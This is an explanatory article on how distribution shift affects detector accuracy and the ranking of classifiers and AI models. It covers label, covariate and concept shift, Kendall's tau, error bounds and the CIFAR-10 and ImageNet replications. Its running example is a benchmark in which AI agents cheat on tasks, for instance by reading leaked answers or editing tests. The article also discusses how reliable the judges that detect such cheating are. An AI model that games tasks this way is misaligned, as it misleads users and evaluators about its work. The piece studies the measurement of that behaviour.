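# How distribution shift affects a detector's ranking of models, and how to test whether the ranking holds

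## What distribution shift is and what it means for a ranking to survive

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Developers train and test a classifier on one body of data, and then people use it on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distributions that generate the two. It often makes a classifier less accurate, and it can change which of several classifiers is best. When people use a classifier to compare AI models, the shift can also change which model looks best.

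Cheating by AI models is a current example. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents (models with tools, working on a task by themselves) assignments that offered a chance to cheat, such as a log file that led to another candidate's answers. In nine of the ten task categories, a language model or another classifier judged from the record of each run whether the agent had tried to cheat. The tenth category measures how far an agent moves its estimates towards the user's opinion. Here are the scores of five of the agents, overall and in one category, software engineering.

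| Model | All ten categories | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |

In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the reporter Patrick Kulp asked whether businesses should weigh the overall figures when they choose a model. A company that used those figures to choose one of these models for fixing bugs, and had ruled out Opus on price, would pick Muse Spark as the next most honest. But on software tasks, the judge caught Muse Spark cheating five times as often as Fable. The category has only about twenty tasks per agent, so chance plays some part, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 40-point gap.

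### Three kinds of shift

Source data are the data developers used to train and test a classifier, and target data are the data the classifier is later used on. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on one hospital's records and then used in another hospital. For the company with the bugs, the source is CheatBench's full set of tasks and the target is the company's own code.

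Let x be an input and y its true class. In the cheating case, x is the record of a run and y is whether the agent cheated in it. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that a given input and a given class occur together. This distribution can be written as p(x) times p(y|x) or as p(y) times p(x|y). The standard kinds of shift change one factor and keep the other fixed.

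In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. The company's runs might be longer than the benchmark's, while any given run would still deserve the same label in both places. A perfect classifier would be unaffected, but Heiser and colleagues note that an imperfect one can get worse, since the inputs it handles badly may have become common. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges that mark web agents' runs as successes or failures. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the true successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18%, 36% and 48% among the longest third. Length alone may not be the cause, but on runs that resemble the longest third, the judges are much worse than an average over all the runs would suggest.

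In label shift, also called prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, a bank might start using its fraud detector on a new type of credit card on which fraud is rarer but fraudulent purchases look the same as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that p(y|x) usually changes too. In this example, a suspicious purchase is less likely to be fraud on the new card.

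In concept shift, the relation between inputs and classes, p(y|x), changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the strict definition, which also keeps p(x) fixed. According to the paper, this shift is expected where classes depend on a frame of reference. Cheating is such a class. An agent that consults a published proof is cheating if the user asked for independent work, but not if the user just wants a proof. The definition of cheating can differ even within one benchmark. A failed attempt to open the planted archive counts as cheating in only one of Phan and colleagues' two mathematics settings.

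The kinds of shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points to changes that meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, and excludes them by requiring p(x|y) to change under covariate shift. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), it can be impossible to know in advance which of the two has happened, and methods that assume one tend to give clearly different estimates from methods that assume the other. It advises assuming label shift where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. A move between hospitals may well change the patients, the share who are ill and the diagnostic criteria at once.

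### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input has some property, such as being a lie or a case of cheating. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 runs and gives each a score of either 0.67 or 0.05, which is meant to be the probability that the agent cheated. It flags the runs that score above 0.5.

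| | Flagged (score 0.67) | Not flagged (score 0.05) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of cases with the property: 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. The flagged rate is the share of all cases that it flags, here 240 of 1,000, or 24%. This differs from the prevalence because it also depends on both kinds of error.

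Real judges of cheating make such errors. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, two language-model judges each agreed with human annotators on 19 of 25 cases (76%). The researchers deliberately picked difficult cases, including many on which the judges disagreed with each other, so this figure probably understates the judges' usual accuracy.

AUC measures how well the scores separate the two classes, independent of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, with a tie counting as half, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5. In the table, the cheating run scores higher 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and the two tie 26% of the time, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. This detector is well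 calibrated because agents cheated in 67% of the runs that scored 0.67 (160 of 240) and 5% of the runs that scored 0.05 (40 of 760).

If the same detector is used where agents cheat in only 2% of runs, and nothing else changes, 10,000 runs will include 200 true cases. The detector flags 160 of them, along with 980 of the 9,800 honest runs. Its sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUC are unchanged, but only 160 of the 1,140 flags are right, about 14%, and it still gives each flagged run a score of 0.67. This pure label shift has made the scores badly calibrated without changing the AUC.

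The same arithmetic applies to working systems. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in clinical agents' runs. The study's strongest judge would be right in 63% of its warnings if 5% of runs had a fault, but in only 25% if 1% did.

When the new prevalence is known, a standard correction is to multiply each class's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Heiser and colleagues give this as an application of Bayes' theorem.

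p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × p_new(y) / p_old(y)

For a flagged run, the cheating class gets 0.67 × 0.02/0.20 and the honest class gets 0.33 × 0.98/0.80. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the correct probability of cheating, 0.14. Because this is below the old threshold of 0.5, applying that threshold to the corrected scores would flag no runs.

A threshold can also fail because every score rises. Suppose the target runs are longer, and length raises every score without changing the order, so that 0.05 becomes 0.55 and 0.67 becomes 0.90. Every run now scores above the 0.5 threshold. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both 100%, so the flags carry no information. The AUC is still 0.85 because it depends only on the order of the scores. A steady AUC on new data shows that the scores still separate the classes, but not that the old threshold still works.

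### Two rankings and two ways to lose one

One kind of ranking orders classifiers by performance. For example, a laboratory tries five cheating detectors on the same labelled runs, sorts them by AUC or accuracy, and hopes that the best one on the source data will also be the best on the target data. The other kind orders AI models, called subject models, by how often a single detector flags their outputs. The CheatBench ranking is largely of this second kind. Because ranking subject models by flagged rate doesn't require the labels that are ordinarily needed to rank detectors by accuracy, such rankings are easy to produce and easy to leave unchecked.

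For subject models, whether the true order changes on the target data is a separate question from whether the detector's ranking still matches the true order.

An experiment by Phan and colleagues suggests that changing the prompts can change the true order of the models. Under the original prompts, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated least, at 37%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. Astra dropped to 4%, Fable to 16% and Muse Spark to 22%, which reversed the order. Judge errors could hardly explain a fall from 47% to 4%, so the agents very probably behaved differently.

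A detector can rank two models in the wrong order even if neither model's behaviour has changed. Suppose model A cheats in 30% of its runs and model B in 20%. The detector never flags an honest run, but it catches half of A's cheating and 90% of B's, perhaps because A hides its cheating better. It flags 15% of A's runs and 18% of B's, so B looks worse. Ameur and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents' success rates, when the rates are corrected on the assumption that the judge makes the same errors for every agent. With enough data, the reported order of two agents reverses exactly when the judge's bias favours the weaker agent by more than the true gap between them.

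Such bias is common enough to worry about. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language-model judges with known correct answers and found that each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company or family. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself.

Published rankings often don't separate the two questions. Phan and colleagues put Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75% and Grok 4.7 at 78%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from the security company Gray Swan, whose cheating test puts Gemini at 62.8% and Grok at 50.9%. The models' true order may be different on Gray Swan's tasks, one of the detectors may be wrong about one of the models, or the three-point gap on the first test may never have been meaningful. We can't tell which from the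 rates alone. We need true labels for each model on the data in question, which is why *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking every pairing of model and judge against known answers.

### How much of a ranking survives

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The five models in the CheatBench table make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Only Muse Spark and Fable change places between the table's two columns, so nine pairs agree and tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

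Those five models make the overall ranking look more reliable than it is. If Grok 4.7, which scores 78% overall and 15% on software, replaces DeepSeek, three pairs reverse and tau is 0.4. Across all nine agents, in the order Phan and colleagues list them, 20 of the 36 pairs agree, 13 reverse and three tie at zero. Tau is about 0.19, which is weak support for choosing a programming assistant by its overall score.

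Even so, Opus 5.5 has the lowest score in both columns, and among the nine agents it ties for first place on software with two others. A buyer who wants only the most honest model would have done well with the overall ranking. The top model can stay first even when tau is low. If the first of five models keeps its place and the other four reverse completely, tau is -0.2. The top model can also change when tau is high, since swapping the top two gives the same 0.8 as swapping Muse Spark and Fable. A company that already has licences for two models needs to know only the order of that pair, and tau for the whole list is a poor guide to it. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Gemini and Grok are three points apart in the overall ranking and could easily swap by chance, but that pair counts as much as a pair forty points apart.

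## What theory says about rankings under shift

Two classifiers change places on new data only if the shift favours the one that was behind by more than the original gap between them. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) uses this condition to diagnose unstable rankings, and notes that it is simple arithmetic. A large fall in accuracy therefore need not change the ranking, since the order stays the same if every classifier loses ten points.

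### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose classifier A is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones, while B is right on 92% and 75%. Their overall accuracy depends on what fraction of the inputs are hard.

| Share of hard inputs | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 1.2 points |
| One sixth | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 86.9% | −2.4 points |

If a share h of the inputs is hard, A's lead is 3(1 − h) − 15h = 3 − 18h percentage points. The ranking reverses once h exceeds one sixth, even though neither classifier has become better or worse at either kind of input.

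A's overall lead over B is a weighted average of its leads in the separate groups, with no negative weights. A therefore can't fall behind under any reweighting if it is at least as good as B in every group. But if B is better in even one group, B comes out ahead on a target consisting mostly of that group. Few users need the ranking to hold under every possible reweighting; for example, someone who is sure that hard inputs will stay below 15% can safely choose A.

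Difficulty often varies by degrees, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a bound for that case. Each input has a difficulty from 0 to 1. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes along this scale. W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target, the average distance the source inputs would have to move along the scale to match the target. The shift can change the overall gap by at most L × W, so a larger gap can't reverse. In the example, with easy inputs at 0 and hard ones at 1, L is 18 points. A's 1.2-point lead is therefore safe up to W = 1.2/18, or about 0.067. A shift of that size raises the share of hard inputs from 10% to one sixth, which is exactly where the order flips.

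To use either result, a tester has to know how the classifiers perform on inputs that are rare in the source data. A test set of 200 inputs with 10% hard ones has only 20 hard inputs, so A's 60% on them has a standard error of about 11 points.

Both results also assume that each classifier's accuracy within a group, or at a given difficulty, stays the same. Concept shift breaks that assumption. With two classes, whenever A and B disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 runs in a group, and A is right on 65 of those, which gives it a 3-point lead. The company then decides to count failed attempts as cheating, as one of CheatBench's mathematics settings does. This changes the correct label for 16 of the runs A had right, 1.6% of the group, so B is now right on 51 of the 100 and takes the lead. The same thing could happen in every group at once, so A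 could lose its overall lead even if it had led in all of them.

### When prevalence or costs change

A detector has a different sensitivity and false-positive rate at each threshold. An ROC curve plots one against the other across all thresholds, with sensitivity on the vertical axis, so a higher curve is better. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, compare detectors by their expected cost per case:

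cost = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Under pure label shift, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same at each threshold, so the ROC curves don't move. Only the weights on the two error rates change. If detector A's curve is at least as high as detector B's everywhere, then for any threshold B might use, A has one with the same false-positive rate and at least the same sensitivity. A therefore does at least as well as B at any prevalence and any relative weight of misses and false alarms, provided someone resets A's threshold for the new conditions. With an old threshold, chosen when cheating was common, A can raise so many false alarms that a worse detector with a stricter threshold does better overall.

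When two models' ROC curves cross, label shift can reverse their ranking. Provost and Fawcett describe two methods of sorting 100 cases, half of them positive. Method P puts 20 of the positives at the top, method N puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom, and each sorts the other 80 cases at random. Both have an AUC of 0.7.

If only 20% of cases are positive and both kinds of error are equally bad, P does best by flagging only the positives it recognises. It misses 60% of the positives, or 12% of all cases, so it is right 88% of the time. N can do no better than flag nothing, which is right 80% of the time. If 80% of cases are positive, N is right 88% of the time by flagging everything except the negatives it recognises, while P can do no better than flag everything, which is right 80% of the time. The AUCs are equal in both cases, so they don't show that the more accurate model changes with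 the share of positives.

Curves that never cross seem to be rare. Provost and Fawcett looked at six medical data sets on which Andrew Bradley had compared six learning methods, and found no classifier that dominated the others on any of them. In their own study with Ron Kohavi, one classifier clearly dominated on only one of ten data sets, though one came close on a few others. On the Satimage data set, the best classifier changed six times as the prevalence and costs varied. But some crossings occur under conditions a user won't encounter. On the Road data set, where the task was to recognise grass, the best classifier changed once. With equal costs, the change comes when about 72% of the cases are grass, so a user who expects far less grass can ignore it.

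Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, objected that real changes in prevalence often change the ROC curves too. This can happen when subclasses within a class grow at different rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of agents that read an answer key and 40% of agents that edit the tests. If the two are equally common, its sensitivity is 65%. If cheating becomes more common mainly through test-editing, and test-editing reaches four fifths of cases, its sensitivity falls to 50%. A detector that is better at catching test-editing could then outperform it. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the objection applies mainly to one of two types of domain. The guarantee is most believable where the class causes the features and the cases within each class stay much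 the same.

### Bounds on target error

Often nobody knows which groups matter or what kind of shift to expect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for any shift between two classes of data. It covers every classifier in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

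target error ≤ source error + d/2 + sampling term + λ

- The source error is the share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- The divergence, d, measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The largest difference for any pair is d/2. Estimating it takes no labels.
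- The sampling term allows for estimating d from m unlabelled inputs on each side. It equals 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m]. Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility: the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.
- The last term, λ, is the error on the source plus the error on the target of whichever classifier in the family has the lowest total. It is large if no single classifier suits both, for instance because the definition of the class has changed. Measuring it takes target labels.

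The proof compares a classifier with that best joint classifier, h*. The classifier's target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most d/2 higher than on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives source error + d/2 + λ, and the sampling term accounts for error in estimating d.

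Linear classifiers with nine features have a VC dimension of 10. For these classifiers, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each side and δ at 5%, the sampling term alone is about 57 percentage points. With a million inputs from each side, it is still about 7 points.

A more basic problem for rankings is that d, λ and the sampling term are the same for every classifier in the family, so the upper limits on target error always come in the same order as the source errors, whatever the shift has done. To prove that A still beats B, we need A's worst case to be better than B's best case, which we get by swapping source and target in the bound. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, A's lead on the source then has to exceed d + 2λ. If d/2 is 5 points and λ is 4 points, A has to lead by more than 18 points, and the leads people argue over are usually much smaller.

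The theory can limit how much accuracy we lose by choosing the worse of two classifiers, even though it doesn't identify which one is worse. Their error rates can't differ by more than the rate at which they disagree, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that a shift changes this rate by at most d/2. If A and B disagree on 2% of source inputs and d/2 is 3 points, their accuracies on the target differ by at most 5 points.

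Assuming covariate shift is not enough to justify dropping λ, even when the source and target inputs look almost identical. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example. Source inputs sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and all belong to class 0, while target inputs sit at the even multiples and all belong to class 1. No input changes class, so this counts as covariate shift, and d is tiny because the two sets are finely interleaved. Yet the best threshold rule for the source is wrong on almost all of the target. Real data are seldom this extreme. Accuracies before and after a shift often follow a straight line much more closely than these bounds suggest, and *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) attributes this to weaker models seldom being right where stronger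 ones are wrong.

### What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can, in general, work out target accuracy without target labels. Even if we know the source distribution perfectly, labels included, and the distribution of target inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier has no unique answer unless our assumptions about the shift determine p(y|x) on the target. Anyone who knew p(y|x) could write down the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier.

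The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with the same source data and the same target inputs, but different labels for some of those inputs. The classifier in the proof predicts class 0 wherever class 1 is likelier in the first world than in the second, and class 1 wherever class 1 is less likely. It therefore makes more errors in the first world than in the second. Any method for estimating its accuracy receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

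The same construction works for rankings. Suppose detectors A and B classify 1,000 target runs, agree on 800 and are both right on 700 of those. If A is right on 150 of the 200 runs where they disagree, its accuracy is 85% and B's is 75%. If A is right on only 50 of them, the accuracies are reversed. The runs and both detectors' outputs are the same in both cases, so telling which detector is better requires either true labels for the runs where they disagree or an assumption that rules out one case.

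The two worlds can both be plausible. Garg and colleagues give an example in which covariate shift and label shift both fit the same data but imply different error rates. The same can happen with the detector from the previous section, which flagged 80% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones in source data where agents cheated in 20% of runs. Suppose it now flags 45% of a new model's runs, and its score is the only evidence we have.

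| | If the shift is covariate shift | If the shift is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | 67% of flagged runs and 5% of the others involve cheating | The detector flags 80% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones |
| True rate of cheating | 33% | 50% |
| Detector's error rate | 18% | 15% |

Compared with a rival model known to cheat in 40% of its runs, the new model is more honest if we assume covariate shift and less honest if we assume label shift. Either assumption leads to a workable estimate. Under covariate shift, we can weight each source example by how much more common its input is in the target data than in the source data, provided the source covers every kind of target input. Under label shift, we can weight it by how much more common its class is. No single method is right in both cases, and every practical estimator, including one that Garg and colleagues propose,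 depends on some such assumption.

### Hand's argument against small gains

Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that newer classifiers' benchmark gains are often smaller than our uncertainty about the problem itself, so those gains may not carry over into use.

Hand starts from the observation that simple methods achieve most of the possible gains in accuracy. On ten randomly selected data sets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with a straight boundary, with the best result he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the largest class. The remaining gains come from finer details of the source data, and he expects those details to change first.

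His main evidence is 92,258 personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear classifier and a more complex decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would not have known all the outcomes it needed for training until about then, so the tree was losing its advantage by the time the bank could have started using it.

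The labels are uncertain too. A bank might define default as three months of missed payments and later find that four months is more useful. Labels can also be wrong. If 5% of each class is mislabelled, a customer with a 10% risk of default appears to have a 14% risk (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%). A bank that rejects everyone above 12% would wrongly reject that customer.

The journal published four replies, and the sharpest disagreement was over what counts as a small gain. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, pointed out that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the same ten data sets. On one, it made nearly six times as many (8.3% against 1.4%). If a zip code reader makes twice as many errors, he wrote, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, likewise said that nobody could call such gains unimportant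 without knowing what the errors cost. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted the zip code example but suspected that the distributions there hardly change. Where they change quickly, he would not put much trust even in a statistically significant cut in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a significance test on the wrong distribution does not show that the gain will carry over.

Friedman and Hand also disagreed about whether drift hurts complex classifiers more. Friedman saw no reason to assume that it does. Most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, and a developer who expects drift can tighten that limit. Hand agreed, but said this helps only if the developer has some idea how much to tighten it. Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, sided with Hand in *Comment* (2006). The oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old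 when a lender starts using it, and the lender may then keep it for three years or more. Gayler thought the tree could eventually become worse than the linear model, though the bank data show only that its lead shrinks.

Stine wanted more real examples of complex models failing. He described a hiring model that disappointed because the economy, the applicants and even the application form had changed by the time the company used it, and he doubted that any model would have coped. His example is evidence that shift can ruin a classifier, but not that it changes which classifier is best. Hand replied that critics could respond to any example he gave by building an even more elaborate model for that kind of drift, but only because they now knew about it.

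Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, agreed with Hand in general but made an exception for unknown costs and class ratios. Plotting each classifier's expected cost across all possible values of these shows where each one performs best, so even a small difference can be meaningful. Like the ROC guarantee, this works only if the cases within each class stay the same, and Holte says the problem of changes within a class remains unsolved.

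Hand's case against small gains depends on drift affecting classifiers unequally. If two classifiers each lose ten points to drift, the better one keeps its half-point lead. His argument is strongest where one method relies on details that another ignores, as with the tree and the linear model, and where the developer can't tell in advance what will change. It is much weaker for two classifiers that make nearly the same mistakes. Friedman's defence of the newer methods holds only if the problem is stable, which he thought more common in science and engineering than in consumer finance, or if the developer knows roughly how much drift to allow for.

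## Rankings on rebuilt and deliberately different test sets

If Hand is right, small gains on a benchmark will often vanish on new data. Researchers can check this by building a new test set, running the existing classifiers on it unchanged, and comparing the scores and ranking with the old ones. How much the result means depends on where the new inputs came from, how people selected them, and who or what labelled them. Collecting and labelling the new data the same way as the original tests whether the ranking survives unintended differences, while deliberately changing the process makes the test harder.

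The first large experiments of this kind, from 2018 to 2020, mostly used image classifiers. Scores fell a lot, but the ranking of the models barely changed. More recent studies of language models have found much less agreement between rankings on the original and new test sets.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing classifiers on the same 10,000 test pictures. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) asked whether years of tuning had merely fitted the classifiers to those pictures.

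The CIFAR-10 pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. The team traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword, then drew new pictures from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in the original proportions. The proportions mattered because some keywords are unexpectedly common. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber". One author took the role of the original student labellers and chose candidates by the original instructions. A second took the role of the original researchers and threw out doubtful pictures. The team removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier on the new pictures until they had finished collecting them. The finished test set had about 2,000 pictures.

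All 30 classifiers were less accurate on the rebuilt test set, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Standard networks fell from about 93% to 85%. But no classifier moved more than four places in the ranking. Based on Recht and colleagues' published table, 24 of the 435 pairs of classifiers changed order and one pair tied, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.89. One of the reversed pairs was originally 1.3 points apart, and the rest were 0.8 points apart or less.

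The high tau depends on the classifiers' wide range of original accuracies, from 82% to 97%. The old ranking was less reliable among the top 11, which were within 1.2 points of each other on the old test. Of their 55 pairs, 14 reversed on the new test, and tau was only 0.49. With 2,000 pictures, each new score is uncertain by more than a point either way, so chance could explain many of these reversals.

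*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The team collected new photos from the same website, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. The new set had 10,000 photos. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, compared with 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, where the team had added newer models. Here are some of the ImageNet models, with their ranks in the full list.

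| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The winner changed, but only because the top few models were almost tied. Scores changed far more than the ranking. With five guesses allowed per photo, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90% accuracy, about what the winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition scored on the old test.

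Recht and colleagues found that a straight line predicts the new accuracies well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test became, on average, a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one. Hand would have expected the lead to shrink. In the 2018 experiment, a training technique called Cutout improved one network by 0.12 points on the old test and by about 1.5 points on the new one. Small gains on this benchmark were clearly not just an illusion, although Cutout is a single example and many other tiny leads reversed.

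The slopes also bear on whether the classifiers had overfitted to the old test sets. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy on the new test sets, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, which their comparison wouldn't detect. An equal loss wouldn't change the ranking, though.

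### How much harder the new photos were

If overfitting didn't cause most of the drop, the new photos were probably harder. The ImageNet team asked at least ten workers about each photo and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who said it belonged to its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos. All three had correct labels, but models' accuracies on them were very different.

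| How the team picked photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old photos' frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any photo with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most frequently selected per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the first set, because the old photos had an average frequency of 71%. The choice among these three rules changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. On all three sets, the new accuracies still followed a straight line.

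In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) objected that the matching was biased because ten workers give a noisy measurement of how clear a photo is. Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear photo and 50% would select an ambiguous one, and eight out of ten workers select a particular photo. The chance that it is ambiguous is 2% if it comes from a cleaned collection where 90% of photos are clear, but 35% if it comes from a raw pool where 30% are clear. Matching old and new photos on their measured frequencies therefore makes the new set more ambiguous than the old one. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remain unexplained.

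This matters a great deal if the drop is taken as evidence that image classifiers are brittle, but much less for the ranking. If Engstrom and colleagues are right, the models kept their order under a bigger change in difficulty than the team intended.

### Why the order can hold while scores fall

In 2018, Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a change in difficulty could produce a straight line. A test set contains easy and hard pictures. A classifier gets a share e of the easy pictures wrong, and its error rate on the hard ones is κ times as high. The classifiers differ in e, but κ is the same for all of them. If a share p of the old pictures and a share q of the new pictures are hard, then

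old error = (1 − p)e + pκe = e[1 + (κ − 1)p]

new error = (1 − q)e + qκe = e[1 + (κ − 1)q]

Dividing the second line by the first removes e, the only thing that differs between classifiers. This leaves new error = r × old error, where

r = [1 + (κ − 1)q] / [1 + (κ − 1)p]

Since accuracy is one minus error,

new accuracy = r × old accuracy − (r − 1)

This is a straight line, and its slope r is above 1 when hard pictures have become more common. Suppose κ is 5 and the share of hard pictures rises from 10% to 30%. If a classifier has a 5% error rate on easy pictures, its overall error rate rises from 7.0% to 11.0%. If another has a 4% error rate on easy pictures, its overall error rate rises from 5.6% to 8.8%. The better classifier stays ahead, and its lead grows from 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

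The order holds because κ is the same for every classifier. In the previous section, κ was 8 for classifier A but only about 3 for classifier B, so adding hard inputs put B ahead. Recht and colleagues found that the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 shared many of their errors, which roughly satisfies the model's assumption.

The model, which Recht and colleagues presented only as an illustration, is too simple to fit all the data. It implies that a classifier scoring 100% on the original test would also score 100% on the new one. The CIFAR-10 line comes close, predicting 96.3%, but the ImageNet line predicts 90.8%. The model also implies that every classifier's error rate grows by the same factor, but on CIFAR-10 the factor ranged from about 1.7 to 3.

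Their 2019 paper replaces the two kinds of picture with a continuous scale. Each photo has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The chance that it gets a photo right is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all the photos gives

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

A new test set changes μ and σ, but both are the same for every classifier, so the more skilled classifier is always more accurate. If we apply the inverse of Φ to each classifier's old and new accuracies, the resulting points fall exactly on a straight line. The fit is close on ImageNet, where a line drawn on that scale through just PNASNet and AlexNet predicts new accuracies of 62.0% for VGG-19 (actual 61.9%) and 25.3% for Fisher vectors (actual 24.1%).

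Both models describe each classifier with a single number, which guarantees a stable order. This works well for classifiers that differ mainly in overall quality, but it can't represent classifiers that do well on different kinds of examples, which are the most likely to swap ranks.

### New text and new labels

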